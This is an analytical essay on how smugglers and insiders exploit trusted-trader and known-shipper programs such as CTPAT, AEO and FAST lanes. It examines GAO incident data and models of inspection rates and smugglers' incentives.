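# How smugglers and insiders exploit trusted-trader and known-shipper status

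## What certified status gives a firm, and what counts as abusing it

Under a trusted-trader program, a customs authority vets a firm and then inspects its cargo less, or clears it faster, than an unvetted firm's. The United States began one in November 2001, two months after the September 11 attacks, and the World Customs Organization introduced an international version in 2007. In air cargo, airlines and freight forwarders similarly vouch for senders they know. Both practices are meant to free officers to check cargo they know less about, but they also make vetted status valuable to people who want to hide what they are shipping.

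Two trucks might reach the World Trade Bridge in Laredo, Texas, on the same morning. One belongs to a certified carrier, has a driver who passed a background check, and is hauling for a certified importer. The carrier sent customs a list of the cargo at least 30 minutes ahead, and officers have checked it for risk factors. The truck enters a reserved lane, stops for about 20 seconds and drives on. The other truck carries the same goods for firms that customs has never vetted, so it waits in the ordinary lanes. If an officer picks it for an X-ray, certified trucks in the queue go ahead of it.

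The details of the first crossing date from 2009, when Sherman reported in *Truck program lures smugglers*, an Associated Press story, that nine out of ten enrolled trucks crossed without anyone looking at their cargo. Borderland Beat (2009), a blog that carried the same story, put traffic in the reserved lane at nearly 700 trucks a day. The difference in how the two trucks are treated may have narrowed since then. Congress has told U.S. Customs and Border Protection (CBP), the agency that staffs the border posts, to plan for scanning every vehicle at land crossings by 2027. But the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, found in 2025 that some crossings have no room for the scanning machines.

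### The exchange

The American program is the Customs Trade Partnership Against Terrorism, or CTPAT (C-TPAT in older documents). It is voluntary, and importers, exporters, carriers, customs brokers, port operators and some foreign manufacturers can apply. GAO's *Supply Chain Security* (2026) counts almost 11,000 participants as of August 2025. By the program's own figures, participants accounted for over 51 percent of US imports by value in fiscal year 2023. Certified status is therefore fairly common among large traders, and a smuggler who wants to exploit it has thousands of firms to choose from.

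Under the U.S. Code, an applicant must show a history of moving cargo in international trade, assess the weak points in its supply chain, and maintain security measures that meet CBP's criteria. The twelve sets of criteria cover areas such as screening employees and business partners, controlling container seals, limiting who can enter a cargo yard, and testing computer systems. The firm also agrees to let CBP's specialists visit and check its security. In return, it becomes eligible for benefits, mainly fewer inspections and faster processing.

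CBP sorts participants into three tiers. A firm enters at Tier 1, "certified", once CBP has checked its own databases for problems with the firm and accepted the firm's written account of its security. It moves to Tier 2, "validated", after a specialist visits and finds that it meets the minimum criteria. Tier 3, "exceeding", is for firms whose practices go beyond the minimum. Under the law, CBP should validate a newly certified firm within a year where practicable, and revalidate it at least every four years.

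So a firm can receive benefits for a time on the strength of its paperwork. The DHS Office of Inspector General's *Improvements Needed in the Process to Certify Carriers* (2011) examined 19 highway carriers that CBP had certified in fiscal year 2009. CBP specialists had since visited 11 of them, and 5 of the 11 did not meet the minimum criteria. Two carriers had left three critical security areas unanswered in their applications but were still certified, and they had fast-lane benefits for about three months before validation. Eleven carriers from two field offices is a small sample, and CBP had by then tightened its procedure. From May 2010, it withheld fast-lane benefits from newly certified Mexican carriers until it had validated them.

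### Scores and lanes

Much of the benefit comes from the lower risk score that certification can bring. CBP's Automated Targeting System applies a set of rules to each arriving shipment to produce this score, which officers use to decide what to inspect. For Tier 1, the law caps the reduction at 20 percent of the threshold above which a shipment counts as high-risk. If the threshold were 100, to use invented figures, a Tier 1 importer's shipment that would have scored 115 could drop below it to 95, while one that would have scored 125 could drop only to 105 and would still be high-risk. The law also provides for reductions at Tiers 2 and 3, without that cap. Officers may still examine any shipment, however low its score, for any reason they think necessary.

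The actual reduction in examinations for certified firms is hard to measure. In an old, undated set of questions and answers, CBP said certified importers were six times less likely than non-members to undergo a security examination and four times less likely to undergo a trade-related one. But when GAO tried to measure the benefits for *Supply Chain Security* (2017), it found CBP's data on examinations, holds and processing times too unreliable to use, and concluded that the agency had probably relied on bad figures since 2012. CBP has since acted on GAO's recommendations, but the sixfold figure is best read as a promotional claim aimed at importers.

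Benefits also differ among members. GAO lists reduced examination rates as a benefit for importers, whose scores fall as their tier rises (exporters have tiers too). Validated highway carriers can use the Free and Secure Trade (FAST) lanes at land borders.

Access to a FAST lane is harder to get than a lower risk score. CBP's *Trusted Traveler Programs* (2015) describes a supply chain in which the manufacturer, carrier, driver and importer must all hold the right status. *Free and Secure Trade*, from Canada's border agency (CBSA), gives the rule for southbound trucks, which need an approved carrier, qualifying goods for an approved importer, and a driver with a valid FAST card. To get the card, a driver goes through database checks, an interview and fingerprinting. These requirements make it hard for an outsider to build a whole certified chain, but a smuggler who can reach a single link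 can rely on the credentials of the honest firms in the rest of it. SENTRI, a similar program for travelers at the Mexican border, gives pre-approved people a faster lane for their cars.

The European Union and many other countries use the title Authorised Economic Operator (AEO). According to the European Commission's *Authorised Economic Operator (AEO) programme*, applicants must be solvent, keep proper books and have clean customs, tax and criminal records. Those who want the security version must also meet security standards. Certified firms face fewer physical and document checks, and customs notifies them in advance when it selects a shipment for a check, which a corrupt employee could exploit. AEO status granted by one member state is recognized by all the others. CBP also has arrangements to recognize validations by other customs authorities, including the EU's, so a firm that one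 country approves by mistake can also be trusted in others.

The equivalent in air cargo is the known shipper, a sender whose legitimacy a carrier or freight forwarder has established under its security program. This means a private company vouches for the sender, and that company may also want the sender's business.

CTPAT has been a convenience for most firms, but it is about to become more like a license for foreign importers. Executive Order 14411, which the Federal Register (2026) published in June, directs CBP to require that a foreign importer of record (the party legally answerable for goods entering the country) either hold CTPAT validation or file through a validated customs broker. Newsroom America's *CBP to Require CTPAT Validation for Foreign Importers of Record* (2026) gives January 5, 2027, as the start date. Brokers will also have to examine corporate charters and financial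 statements before they accept a client as American. The trade has already noticed the value of validation. In TLR's *Client Alert* (2026), a customs broker explains the coming requirements to foreign clients and mentions that it is validated.

### Three conditions for abuse

CBP's own term for trouble involving a member is "security incident", and the term is very broad. It covers a seizure or violation in which a certified firm was involved, at fault or not. Officials told GAO that staff may log every participant connected with a seizure before anyone has worked out which of them was culpable. That makes sense for an agency that wants to hear about every problem. It is less useful for finding out whether the status itself helped the smuggler. For that, three conditions have to hold together:

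1. Someone held the status, or claimed to hold it, in connection with the shipment.
2. The status reduced the scrutiny that the shipment faced.
3. Someone used that reduction to move contraband.

The word "claimed" is included to cover a thief who presents another firm's credentials. The "someone" in the last condition can be a person the certified firm has never heard of, so a firm's status can be abused even if the firm itself did not abuse it.

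A certified airline may turn out to be carrying a stranger's drugs. GAO gives a real example, an air carrier that transported khat, a controlled substance, into a large US airport. The airline held the status, so it meets the first condition, but it probably doesn't meet the second. The reduced inspections that GAO describes go mainly to importers, and an airline's certification doesn't obviously make officers less likely to inspect a given parcel. Without more facts, this is an incident rather than an abuse. It would be an abuse if the parcel had skipped some screening because its sender passed for a known shipper.

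A certified customs broker who files entry papers for a crooked importer raises much the same problem. This case matters more for the statistics because brokers are the largest group among the certified firms in CBP's incident log. GAO's *Supply Chain Security* (2008) found that members other than importers received a CBP contact, training and access to other members, and that validation added nothing further, so the broker's membership gave the client's container no advantage. The new rule for foreign importers complicates this because a validated broker will be able to get goods into the country that the client could not enter alone, which will give a crooked client good reason to look for a careless broker. But admission and light inspection are separate benefits, so the second condition still fails if officers inspect the client's goods at the ordinary rate.

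Smugglers can abuse certified status even when officers inspect the truck. FreightWaves' *FAST driver caught with large drug shipment* reports a case in which a physical search turned up bundles of drugs between the pallets, and CBP arrested the driver and revoked his FAST privileges. SecurityInfoWatch (2007) reports an older case, in which a marijuana seizure put a truck driver in the Imperial County jail. Scrutiny has to mean the chance of inspection that the smuggler faced when the load set out, because a definition based on whether a search took place would cover only the loads that got through, which nobody knows about. If the truck was travelling on a lower score or through the FAST lane, and someone had counted on that, the status was abused even though the smuggling failed.

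But a driver's FAST card does not settle the matter by itself. A cardholder hauling for an uncertified importer is not entitled to use the fast lane, so the card may not have helped the load get through. Press accounts of seizures often mention the card but not which lane the truck used, which makes the second condition hard to check from the outside. The third can be just as hard to check, because it depends on what the smuggler was relying on.

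### Five routes to the reduced scrutiny

Smugglers can benefit from trusted status in five ways, which differ in who knowingly takes part and which safeguard fails.

| Route | Who knows | Which check fails |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupting a certified firm's staff | The bribed or threatened employee, often without the owners | The firm's control over its own people |
| Using an unwitting holder | Only the smugglers | Control of the cargo or vehicle on its way to the border |
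| Stealing an identity or code | The thief, and any insider who supplied the data | Proof that whoever presents the credential is entitled to it |
| Obtaining status through a front company | The people who run the company | Vetting at admission, and later validation |
| Corrupting the official who selects cargo | The official and the smugglers; the carrier may or may not | The authority's supervision of its own officers |

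A background check is a weak defense against the corruption of staff because it covers only what an employee has already done, and the bribe or threat may come years later. An unwitting holder is a vetted firm or person whose status smugglers use without the holder's knowledge. The firm's paperwork is accurate and its employees are honest, but smugglers add contraband to the load somewhere between the factory and the border. Better seals and vehicle searches might help in these cases, but better vetting of the firm would not.

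In cases of theft, the real holder takes no part in the shipment. Criminals sometimes steal a company's name. At container ports, they may steal a release code, also called a PIN code, which is the reference number that lets a driver collect a particular container from the terminal. If the terminal checks the code but not the driver's identity, the wrong driver can collect the container.

A front company is a firm whose real or apparent trade hides an illegal one. The deception starts with the application, and CTPAT's requirement of a history of moving cargo is a real obstacle, since smugglers must either build up years of plausible trade or buy a firm that already has them. That difficulty may push them toward using other people's firms. Borderland Beat cites Roberto Ramirez de la Parra, then chief of operations at Mexico's customs agency, as saying that smugglers used to set up fly-by-night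 businesses but had moved on to major trucking corporations. This is one official's impression, but it fits the incentives the requirement creates.

Corrupting an official differs somewhat from the other routes. Brink's *Ex-CBP officer used emoji code* describes a former CBP officer who let 477 kilos of Sinaloa Cartel drugs cross the border. Such an officer can wave through a vehicle that has no trusted status, in which case the first of the three conditions is not met. The route still belongs with the others because it also gives the smuggler a smaller chance of inspection, and because an officer can use a load's certified status as an excuse for not inspecting it. None of CTPAT's twelve sets of criteria would stop it, since they all apply to the firm.

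## How often certified firms turn up in smuggling cases

In the CTPAT Pilot Program Act of 2023, Congress told GAO to examine how often certified firms turn up in security incidents. GAO reported in January 2026 that about 2,200 of the roughly 215,000 incidents in the cargo supply chain in fiscal years 2020 through 2024, or 1 percent, involved a CTPAT participant. Those incidents involved 480 firms, about 4 percent of the almost 11,000 in the program.

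The 1 percent is weak evidence that CTPAT works, because of how CBP counts parcels, how it has kept its records, and the inspections that certified firms avoid. Some people who advise CTPAT members have nonetheless taken it as a sign that the program works. The same audit's figures on importers make a better case for the program.

### Two sets of records

GAO took the 215,000 total from SEACATS, the system in which CBP records the property it seizes, and the 2,200 total from a spreadsheet that staff at CTPAT headquarters maintain. Each day, these staff search the previous 24 hours of seizures for firms in the program and type the details into the spreadsheet. They also search some other CBP systems.

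The smaller count isn't entirely a subset of the larger one, though it should be. In fiscal 2020, the spreadsheet had 62 incidents involving certified rail carriers, while SEACATS had only 52 involving trains of any kind. This is probably because the spreadsheet includes cases of people entering illegally, which SEACATS includes only if officers also seized something. One of GAO's examples is a rail carrier that brought two people into the country illegally. The spreadsheet lists 45 cases of "entry without inspection" for that year.

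Both sets of records contain only what officers found. GAO also left fraud outside the scope of its audit, so its figures can't show how many firms lied to get into the program. CTPAT members can get reduced inspections in 45 other countries under CBP's agreements with foreign customs authorities, but CBP's seizure records would not normally include what officers find there. Because the figures cover only the US, they also can't show how often AEO firms in Europe or elsewhere turn up in smuggling cases.

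Even the American total varies by source. *CBP Updates Customs Enforcement Statistics*, a summary by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, gives 48,444 trade seizures for fiscal 2024, about 3,000 more than the number of incidents GAO counted for that year. The figure for fiscal 2025 is 57,360.

### Brokers, airlines and shipping lines

Customs brokers are the largest group of certified firms in the table, but air and sea carriers appear in the most incidents. An incident involving several kinds of certified firm is counted once for each kind, so the rows add up to 2,552, although there were 2,200 incidents.

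| Type of certified firm | Firms with an incident | Incidents, fiscal 2020–2024 | Incidents per firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customs brokers | 153 | 331 | 2.2 |
| Highway carriers, US–Canada | 71 | 240 | 3.4 |
| Highway carriers, US–Mexico | 58 | 66 | 1.1 |
| Importers | 49 | 61 | 1.2 |
| Sea carriers | 34 | 654 | 19.2 |
| Air carriers | 31 | 888 | 28.6 |
| Consolidators | 31 | 61 | 2.0 |
| Foreign manufacturers | 22 | 26 | 1.2 |
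| Rail carriers | 22 | 208 | 9.5 |
| All others | 9 | 17 | 1.9 |

GAO does not explain the difference, but it probably reflects the kind of work these firms do. A broker acts for many importers, and one bad shipment from any of them puts the broker on the list. Airlines and shipping lines carry cargo for many customers they know little about. Few of these carriers belong to the program, so the same ones appear repeatedly. One airline was involved in 76 incidents in about six months of 2024.

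Air and sea carriers together make up less than 1 percent of participants, which means fewer than about 110 firms. Sixty-five of them had at least one incident, so a certified airline or shipping line that stayed off the list for all five years was probably in the minority. Importers are at the other extreme. They make up 30 percent of participants, or about 3,300 firms, and only 49 of them turned up at all. (These rates are rough, because GAO's membership figures are for August 2025 and firms join and leave.)

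Across all types, 320 of the 480 firms had a single incident and 160 had more than one. The number of firms at fault is unknown. CBP carried out its standard investigation only 35 times in the five years, so the records rarely show whether a carrier was corrupt or was deceived by a customer.

### The jump in 2024

From fiscal 2020 to 2023, the spreadsheet gained between 245 and 389 incidents a year, according to GAO's breakdown of incident types. In 2024 it gained 1,043, more than four times the previous year's number. CBP officials told GAO that around this time they had begun to record seizures of the chemicals used to make fentanyl and seizures with small trademark violations. Intellectual property cases rose from 0 to 374, and cases in the "other" category, which includes ammunition, weapon parts and unsafe consumer products, rose from 16 to 371. Together, these two categories account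 for about nine-tenths of the increase.

Over the five years, drugs were the most common type of incident among certified firms, at 49 percent. But these firms' incidents logged as drugs fell by half in 2024, from 200 to 99, while drug incidents in the supply chain as a whole rose from 13,576 to 17,585. The officials' explanation accounts for the rise in the total but not for this fall. The way staff classified cases may partly explain it. The spreadsheet has separate categories for prescription and over-the-counter medicines, and these rose from 13 incidents to 130. SEACATS puts controlled medicines under drugs. If the spreadsheet's medicines are also counted as drugs, the certified firms' total barely changed, from 213 in 2023 to 229 in 2024.

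The new recording rules also show that the 1 percent figure compares mismatched counts. SEACATS had always included counterfeit goods, its largest category, with more than 76,000 incidents from 2020 to 2023. The CTPAT spreadsheet had two intellectual property cases in those four years. GAO was therefore dividing a count that left out nearly all counterfeits by one that included them.

For 2024 alone, when staff recorded both, certified firms' share of incidents was about 2.3 percent. The change at sea was much larger. Incidents involving certified sea carriers equaled less than 2 percent of all sea incidents in 2023 and almost 18 percent in 2024. Shipping lines are unlikely to have become ten times worse in a year, so staff had probably been leaving out many incidents of a kind they now record.

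### Gaps in the spreadsheet

Headquarters staff do not add incidents to the spreadsheet if CTPAT's field offices discover them or firms report them. Those go into a separate system, the CTPAT Portal, as written notes. The program's acting director told GAO that, as far as he knew, firms did not often report incidents, but CBP officials had no figure. CT Strategies, a consultancy that advises CTPAT members, writes, however, that in many cases members themselves identify possible violations or breaches. If so, the spreadsheet omits some of the program's failures and also some of its successes, such as when a carrier finds drugs in its own trailer and calls customs, as members are supposed to do.

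Many of the records that staff did enter are incomplete. Of these, 1,493, or 39 percent, lack a description of what officers seized. Another 83 lack the type of incident and 35 lack the place. Newark has both an airport and a seaport, and GAO found nine records that specified which one was meant and 323 others that left this out, gave the wrong state or misspelled the name.

Some seizures probably appear more than once. Staff enter a row for each violation and each participant, and a firm in both the security and trade-compliance sides of the program can get two rows for the same event. GAO found four rows with the same date, place, drug and amount but four different participants, and CBP officials agreed that these could be one seizure. The percentages imply that the spreadsheet has about 3,800 rows, from which GAO estimated 2,200 incidents.

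Duplicates inflate the count, and missing field reports shrink it. GAO judged the data good enough for approximate numbers but warned that the total might be an undercount. CBP has since changed its procedure. Under a plan it gave GAO in April 2026, it will record all incidents in the Portal, including those reported by field offices and the firms, and check a random sample every quarter. That should make later counts more useful, but it could also make them jump again without any change in smuggling.

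### What the 1 percent can support

*Keeping The Chain Secure* (2026), an article by the trade law firm Braumiller Law Group, says that certified firms' tiny share of incidents "proves the program works." CT Strategies more cautiously writes that the small share supports CBP's approach of certifying firms by risk, and that a firm "involved" in a seizure may only have been part of the shipping process. Both businesses sell advice to CTPAT members, but their argument is somewhat persuasive. If firms with just over half of US imports by value have only 1 percent of the incidents, they look about a hundred times safer per dollar of goods than other firms.

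Much of that gap is due to parcels. Express consignment carriers, which deliver packages door to door, account for 173,972 of the 214,941 incidents, or 81 percent. A packet of pills and a container of cocaine each count as one incident, though the packet adds almost nothing to the value of imports. Without the express incidents, about 41,000 recorded incidents remain, and the 2,200 involving certified firms equal about 5 percent of that number. This is an upper bound on certified firms' share of the remaining recorded incidents, because some of the 2,200 may also involve express parcels, which GAO does not separate.

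Five percent is still far below half, so the defenders' reading still holds after this correction, though less strongly. But a low share would not show that the program caused it. A large company with a long trade record has a lot to lose from a drug seizure and might smuggle very little whether or not it had joined CTPAT. To find out what certification adds, CBP would have to compare firms before and after they join, or compare them with similar firms outside the program.

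CBP's *Accountability and transparency features in the United States’ Customs Trade Partnership* (2024) gives three performance measures: members' rate of compliance with the security criteria (98 percent), the money importers saved through fewer examinations, and members' share of imports. None of these measures how often members turn up in smuggling cases. GAO pointed out in 2026 that proper performance measures might show no improvement in members' involvement in incidents, in which case CBP should not be lowering their risk scores. CBP has since written a five-year plan with outcome measures.

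### The effect of fewer inspections

Officers find contraband partly by opening cargo, and they are supposed to open less of it when the importer is certified. This lowers certified firms' share of seizures even if their share of smuggling stays the same.

Suppose, in an invented example, that smugglers send 10,000 loads, 400 with certified firms and 9,600 with others. If officers inspect 1 percent of certified cargo and 4 percent of the rest, they would find 4 of the certified loads and 384 of the others. Certified firms would then account for about 1 percent of the seizures but 4 percent of the smuggling. If officers inspect certified cargo 1/k as often as other cargo, and certified firms' share of seizures is p, their share of the smuggling is kp / (kp + 1 − p), which is close to kp when p is small.

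The fourfold difference in this example is only illustrative, and CBP's published ratios are old. According to a 2014 CBP guide quoted in GAO's 2017 audit, Tier 2 members' shipments were about 3.5 times less likely than non-members' to undergo a security examination, and Tier 3 members' shipments were 9 times less likely. In a budget document for fiscal 2016, the figure for certified importers as a group was 4 to 6 times less likely, counting both security and compliance examinations.

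The data for 2011 to 2015 that GAO found unreliable did not consistently show lower examination rates for certified shipments, which surprised the program's director. In July 2017, CBP gave GAO preliminary new rates by tier and mode of transport, but GAO's public follow-up does not include them. In its 2024 article, CBP estimated that fewer examinations saved importers $46 million in fiscal 2023, but did not give an examination rate.

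So the correction could be zero or large. If officers really inspected certified cargo one-ninth as often as other cargo, the 1 percent share of seizures would imply about 8 percent of the smuggling. With parcels excluded, the share of seizures is 5 percent, which would imply about a third of the smuggling.

These estimates are probably too high, for two reasons. Officers also act on tips and use drug dogs, which may lead them to a certified truck as readily as to any other. And the calculation assumes all certified firms get the same benefit, although four-fifths of the incidents in the table involve air, sea and rail carriers or customs brokers, whose own status probably does little to reduce inspections.

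The correction makes more sense for importers, whose risk scores do fall. They were involved in 61 incidents in five years. Multiplying by nine to allow for the inspections they avoid gives about 550, or a little over 1 percent of the 41,000 incidents outside the express trade, for firms that bring in roughly half of US imports by value. This is the best argument for the program in GAO's audit. The figure depends on the same faulty spreadsheet, and it doesn't measure how much contraband each incident involved. But the count would have to be many times too low for certified importers' share of incidents to match their share of trade.

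Highway carriers on the Mexican border also deserve attention because they can use the FAST lanes. They had 66 incidents in five years, but only 6 a year from 2022 on. Incidents involving all trucks fell from 1,361 in 2021 to 574 in 2024, so the drop may have little to do with certification. Yet where CBP noted the location, most of its suspensions and removals of certified firms concerned the southwest border, which suggests that it took these few cases more seriously than the hundreds involving airlines. CBP could learn more about both groups by inspecting a random sample of their cargo at the same rate as everyone else's and comparing the results.

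## When a lower inspection rate attracts smugglers

One argument against trusted lanes is that they attract the people they are meant to exclude. A rational smuggler will want to ship under a certified name if certified status lowers the chance of inspection, smugglers can find out who has it, and getting hold of it costs them less than it saves. Past seizures are a poor guide to what smugglers will do once they understand how a program works.

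The evidence that certification lowers members' chance of inspection is mixed. *Securing the Containerized Supply Chain* (Bakshi and Gans, 2010) cites a University of Virginia survey conducted for CBP. Of the 814 importers who answered the question, 35 percent reported fewer inspections, 44 percent no change and 7 percent more. CBP found this encouraging because it had greatly increased inspections since 2001, so even "no change" could be a benefit.

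In Europe, anyone can check a company's AEO status on a public European Commission web page, as Nikoofal, Pourakbar and Gümüş (2022) note in *Securing Containerized Supply Chain through Public and Private Partnership*. Elsewhere, some firms have advertised their trusted-trader membership.

The cost of certification to a smuggler is harder to judge. Importers in the Virginia survey spent an average of about $66,000 on compliance in 2005, compared with $35,000 on security in their last full year before joining, so certification cost an honest firm roughly $31,000 a year. A smuggler faces different demands, which might include paying a bribe or spending years building a plausible trading history.

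### The smuggler's calculation

A simple model shows how much trusted status helps someone who sends many similar loads. The figures below are invented, but Bakshi and Gans give a similar inspection rate, 5 to 6 percent, for non-members' containers at the time.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| q₀ | Chance that officers inspect a load without status | 5 percent |
| q₁ | Chance that officers inspect a load with status | 1 percent |
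| d | Chance that an inspection finds the contraband | 80 percent |
| V | Profit if the load gets through | $100,000 |
| L | Loss if officers catch it | $150,000 |
| C | One-off cost of obtaining status | $500,000 |

If a load's chance of inspection is q, officers catch it with probability qd. Its expected profit is (1 − qd)V − qdL, which simplifies to V − qd(V + L). Status lowers q from q₀ to q₁, so the expected gain on each load is:

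d(q₀ − q₁)(V + L)

With the figures in the table, this is 0.8 × 0.04 × $250,000, or $8,000. Status that costs $500,000 pays for itself after 63 loads.

A smuggler without status probably won't last that long. On average, officers catch a smuggler for the first time on load number 1/(qd), which is 25 without status and 125 with it. The chance of getting the first 25 loads through is 36 percent without status and 82 percent with it. These figures assume that inspections are independent, so a tip or a suspicious pattern would end the run sooner.

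### Revocation and checks on everyone

If customs revokes the status as soon as it catches one load, the smuggler can use it for 125 loads on average, so it is worth 125 × $8,000, or $1 million. In symbols, its value is (q₀/q₁ − 1)(V + L). The find rate d cancels out because better searches make the status more valuable on each load but also end its use sooner. The value depends instead on the ratio between the two inspection rates.

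Revocation therefore limits what a smuggler would pay for the status only if customs acts quickly. If customs waits until the tenth detection to revoke it, the status is worth $10 million. GAO describes a CTPAT participant that faced no enforcement action over an incident in 2021 and was then involved in dozens more before CBP suspended it two years later. That participant may have been an innocent carrier with bad customers, but the same delay would have helped a guilty one.

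The limit is also weaker when the status belongs to someone other than the smuggler. If officers find drugs that a smuggler has hidden in an honest firm's trailer, the smuggler loses the drugs, but the firm loses its status. The smuggler can then use another firm, and the only new step is getting access to its trailers.

Trusted status is worth much less to a smuggler when officers also check loads at random, regardless of status. Suppose they inspect an extra 2 percent of all loads this way. The chance of inspection rises to 6.9 percent without status and to about 3 percent with it. The average run falls from 125 loads to 42 for a smuggler with status, and from 25 to 18 for one without. The gain per load stays at about $7,800, but the smuggler collects it on far fewer loads, so the status is worth only about $330,000, which is less than it costs.

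A check on every load has an even larger effect. If a scanner examines every truck and finds the contraband only 10 percent of the time, the average run is about 9 loads with status and 7 without. Status is then worth less than $70,000. This supports the plan to scan every vehicle at land crossings, but it assumes that each scan has an independent chance of finding the contraband. A scanner that cannot detect a particular kind of concealment will miss it every time.

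### Trial runs

Smugglers may be able to work out an authority's secret ratings by experiment. Chakrabarti and Strauss (2002), in *Carnival Booth*, made this argument about airline passengers. Since 1999, American airports had used a computer system called CAPS to identify the passengers who looked most dangerous and select them for closer checks. The profile was secret, but after September 11 the checks covered passengers themselves as well as their checked bags, so people could tell whether the system had selected them. A terrorist group could send its members on ordinary flights, carrying nothing illegal, to learn which of them the system treated as low-risk.

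In Chakrabarti and Strauss's example, an airport has enough staff to search 8 percent of passengers more closely. If it selects them all at random, each passenger has an 8 percent chance of a closer search. If it selects 6 percent by profile and 2 percent at random, someone who never fits the profile has only a 2 percent chance. They assumed that a closer search would catch an armed attacker 75 percent of the time, and ordinary screening 25 percent. Random selection would then catch 29 percent of attackers, while the mixed system would catch 26 percent of those who had tested it exhaustively.

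They also ran simulations to see how much testing this would take. The profile did worse than random selection once a group waited for four trips without a closer search before attacking, and making the profile more accurate made little difference. The gap was only three percentage points and depended on detection rates they chose arbitrarily. Still, the example shows that a targeting system can do worse than random selection if the people it targets can see its decisions.

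Martonosi and Barnett (2006), in *How Effective Is Security Screening of Airline Passengers?*, replied that a trial run can also deter an attacker. They imagined a lone terrorist who has a 60 percent chance of being flagged and who will attack only if the chance of success is at least 25 percent. Ordinary screening would stop the attack 20 percent of the time, and the closer screening given to flagged passengers would stop it 85 percent of the time. Without a trial run, the chance of success is 41 percent, so the terrorist goes ahead. After a trial run, the terrorist gives up if flagged, and the chance of a successful attack falls to 32 percent.

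This reply is less persuasive for smuggling, because a trafficker who learns that one firm's cargo attracts inspections can switch to another firm, and can tolerate losing some loads. Martonosi and Barnett also doubted that a group has an endless supply of members whose ratings are unrelated, since intelligence agencies may spot the connections between them. This point applies better to cargo, because customs may notice that several firms share an owner or an address.

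Low inspection rates also make trial runs a slow way to find out whether a firm has trusted status. With the rates in the table, a harmless load passes without inspection 99 percent of the time if it has trusted status and 95 percent of the time if it doesn't, so a smuggler learns almost nothing from one clean crossing. It would take about 73 clean crossings in a row before such a run was 20 times as likely for a trusted firm as for an untrusted one. CAPS was easier to test because its profile stayed the same for long periods and tended to select the same people.

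Chakrabarti and Strauss suggested hiding from passengers whether they had been flagged, for example by scanning selected luggage in more detail out of their sight. Such secrecy helps little when a firm's trusted status is listed on a public register or gives access to a marked lane, or when customs warns certified firms of checks in advance, as in the EU.

Both papers favor better screening of everyone over better profiling. In Martonosi and Barnett's model, improving both ordinary screening and closer searches by five points raises the chance of stopping an attacker by five points. Improving the profile's accuracy by five points raises that chance by only 1.5 points, given their rough estimates of the other figures. Searches for contraband are also harder to test than a profile, because the tester has to carry something illegal.

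### What a certified firm's own security adds

Certification is meant to make a firm's cargo harder to tamper with, and the smuggler's calculation above leaves this out. In the example, officers catch 4 percent of loads without status and 0.8 percent of loads with it. If the certified firm's guards, seals and searches stop just over 3 percent of the attempts that would have succeeded at an ordinary firm, the smuggler gains nothing by choosing the certified one. This assumes that the smuggler loses as much when the firm discovers a load as when customs does. Inspections are so rare that a small improvement in the firm's security can make up for losing most of them. But this security does little against a front company or an employee who knows how to get around it.

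Bakshi and Gans built a model around this idea. CBP moves first and decides how often to inspect containers and audit members. Firms then decide whether to join CTPAT, and terrorists choose the container that gives them the best chance of getting a weapon into the country. CBP's best policy is generally to make every container that it inspects an equally poor choice. Suppose a weapon in a given container has a chance x of getting past all the security before the final inspection, and CBP can hold the overall chance of success down to t. With d as before, CBP should inspect the container with probability:

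p = (1 − t/x)/d

Suppose inspections detect 80 percent of weapons, and the goal is to hold a weapon's chance of getting through to 20 percent. If a weapon in an uninspected container would have a 25 percent chance of getting through, that container needs inspection 25 percent of the time. If the chance would be 40 percent, it needs inspection 62.5 percent of the time. At these rates, a weapon has the same 20 percent chance in either container. Members get fewer inspections because their cargo is safer to begin with, so the lower rate doesn't attract terrorists. Bakshi and Gans found that, when inspection capacity is limited, such a program reduces the expected loss from an attack without raising costs for trading firms.

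This result depends on members maintaining their security. Without audits, a firm could take the benefits without paying for the security. If the penalty for cheating is γ times the benefit of membership (less the cost of the audit), CBP should audit a fraction 1/(1 + γ) of members each year. A penalty equal to the benefit means auditing half of them. CBP was then planning to revalidate firms every three years. At the legal minimum of once every four years, a quarter of members would be audited each year, and the penalty would have to be three times the benefit, even if firms could not predict when their audits would come. Suspension and removal, the penalties GAO describes, probably fall short of that. Bakshi and Gans acknowledged that their audit rate might be too high because they left out the other benefits of membership.

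They also found that CBP might have reason to inspect some high-risk containers more than security requires, because the delays would push firms to join. In the smuggler's calculation, the extra inspections would raise q₀ and make stolen or corrupted status more valuable.

In Nikoofal and colleagues' later model, the adversary sees which firms are members and how much security each one has, then chooses a target and how much effort to put in. Let W be a firm's attractiveness as a target, calculated from its cargo volume, its risk factor and the damage an undetected attack would do. Let S be its total security, including any help from the government. The inspection rate needed to deter the adversary is (W − S)/(dW). If d is 80 percent and W is 100, deterrence requires inspecting half of the firm's containers when S is 60 and none when S is 100.

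Making membership public does no harm in this model because it shows the adversary which firms are best defended. A lane with no inspections can also be safe, but only under narrow conditions. When Nikoofal and colleagues applied the model to ten large US importers, using partly assumed figures, only Walmart and Target qualified for such a lane, and only when inspection capacity was low. They also describe a 2017 model by Bagchi and Paul in which the government can spend on both espionage and inspections, and tends to spend too little on espionage.

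In the models by Bakshi and Gans and by Nikoofal and colleagues, firms may neglect security or decline to join, but none works for the adversary. Both models are therefore most useful for cases where an outsider hides contraband in an honest firm's cargo.

### How many smugglers get in

A trusted lane can let some smugglers through and still help officers catch more overall, as long as they use the time they save to inspect other cargo. *Assessing the Security Benefits of a Trusted Traveler Program* (Jackson, Chan and LaTourrette, 2011), from the research institute RAND Corporation, tested this with a model of airport screening. Attackers in the model could apply for trusted status themselves, or recruit, trick or coerce people who had it. To guard against coercion, the model always kept at least a quarter of normal screening for trusted travelers.

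In one set of runs, ordinary screening missed 20 of every 100 attackers. The background check for trusted status rejected 70 percent of the attackers who applied, but also 20 percent of the innocent applicants. If half the public applied and no attackers did, the number of attackers who got through fell to 8.9 per 100. It was 16.7 if half the attackers applied and 19.6 if all of them did. These figures assume the best possible cut in screening for trusted travelers, which a real agency would not know how to choose. With a check that rejected 90 percent of attackers and 10 percent of innocent applicants, 13.3 got through even when every attacker applied.

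Much of this pattern can be explained by comparing the share of smuggled loads that have trusted status with the share of all cargo that does. Call these shares s and m, and suppose officers inspect trusted cargo at a rate q₁ and other cargo at a higher rate q₀. A smuggled load's average chance of inspection is then sq₁ + (1 − s)q₀. If officers made the same total number of inspections but inspected all cargo at one rate, that chance would be mq₁ + (1 − m)q₀. The trusted lane therefore changes the chance by (m − s)(q₀ − q₁), which is an increase if s is smaller than m and a decrease if s is larger.

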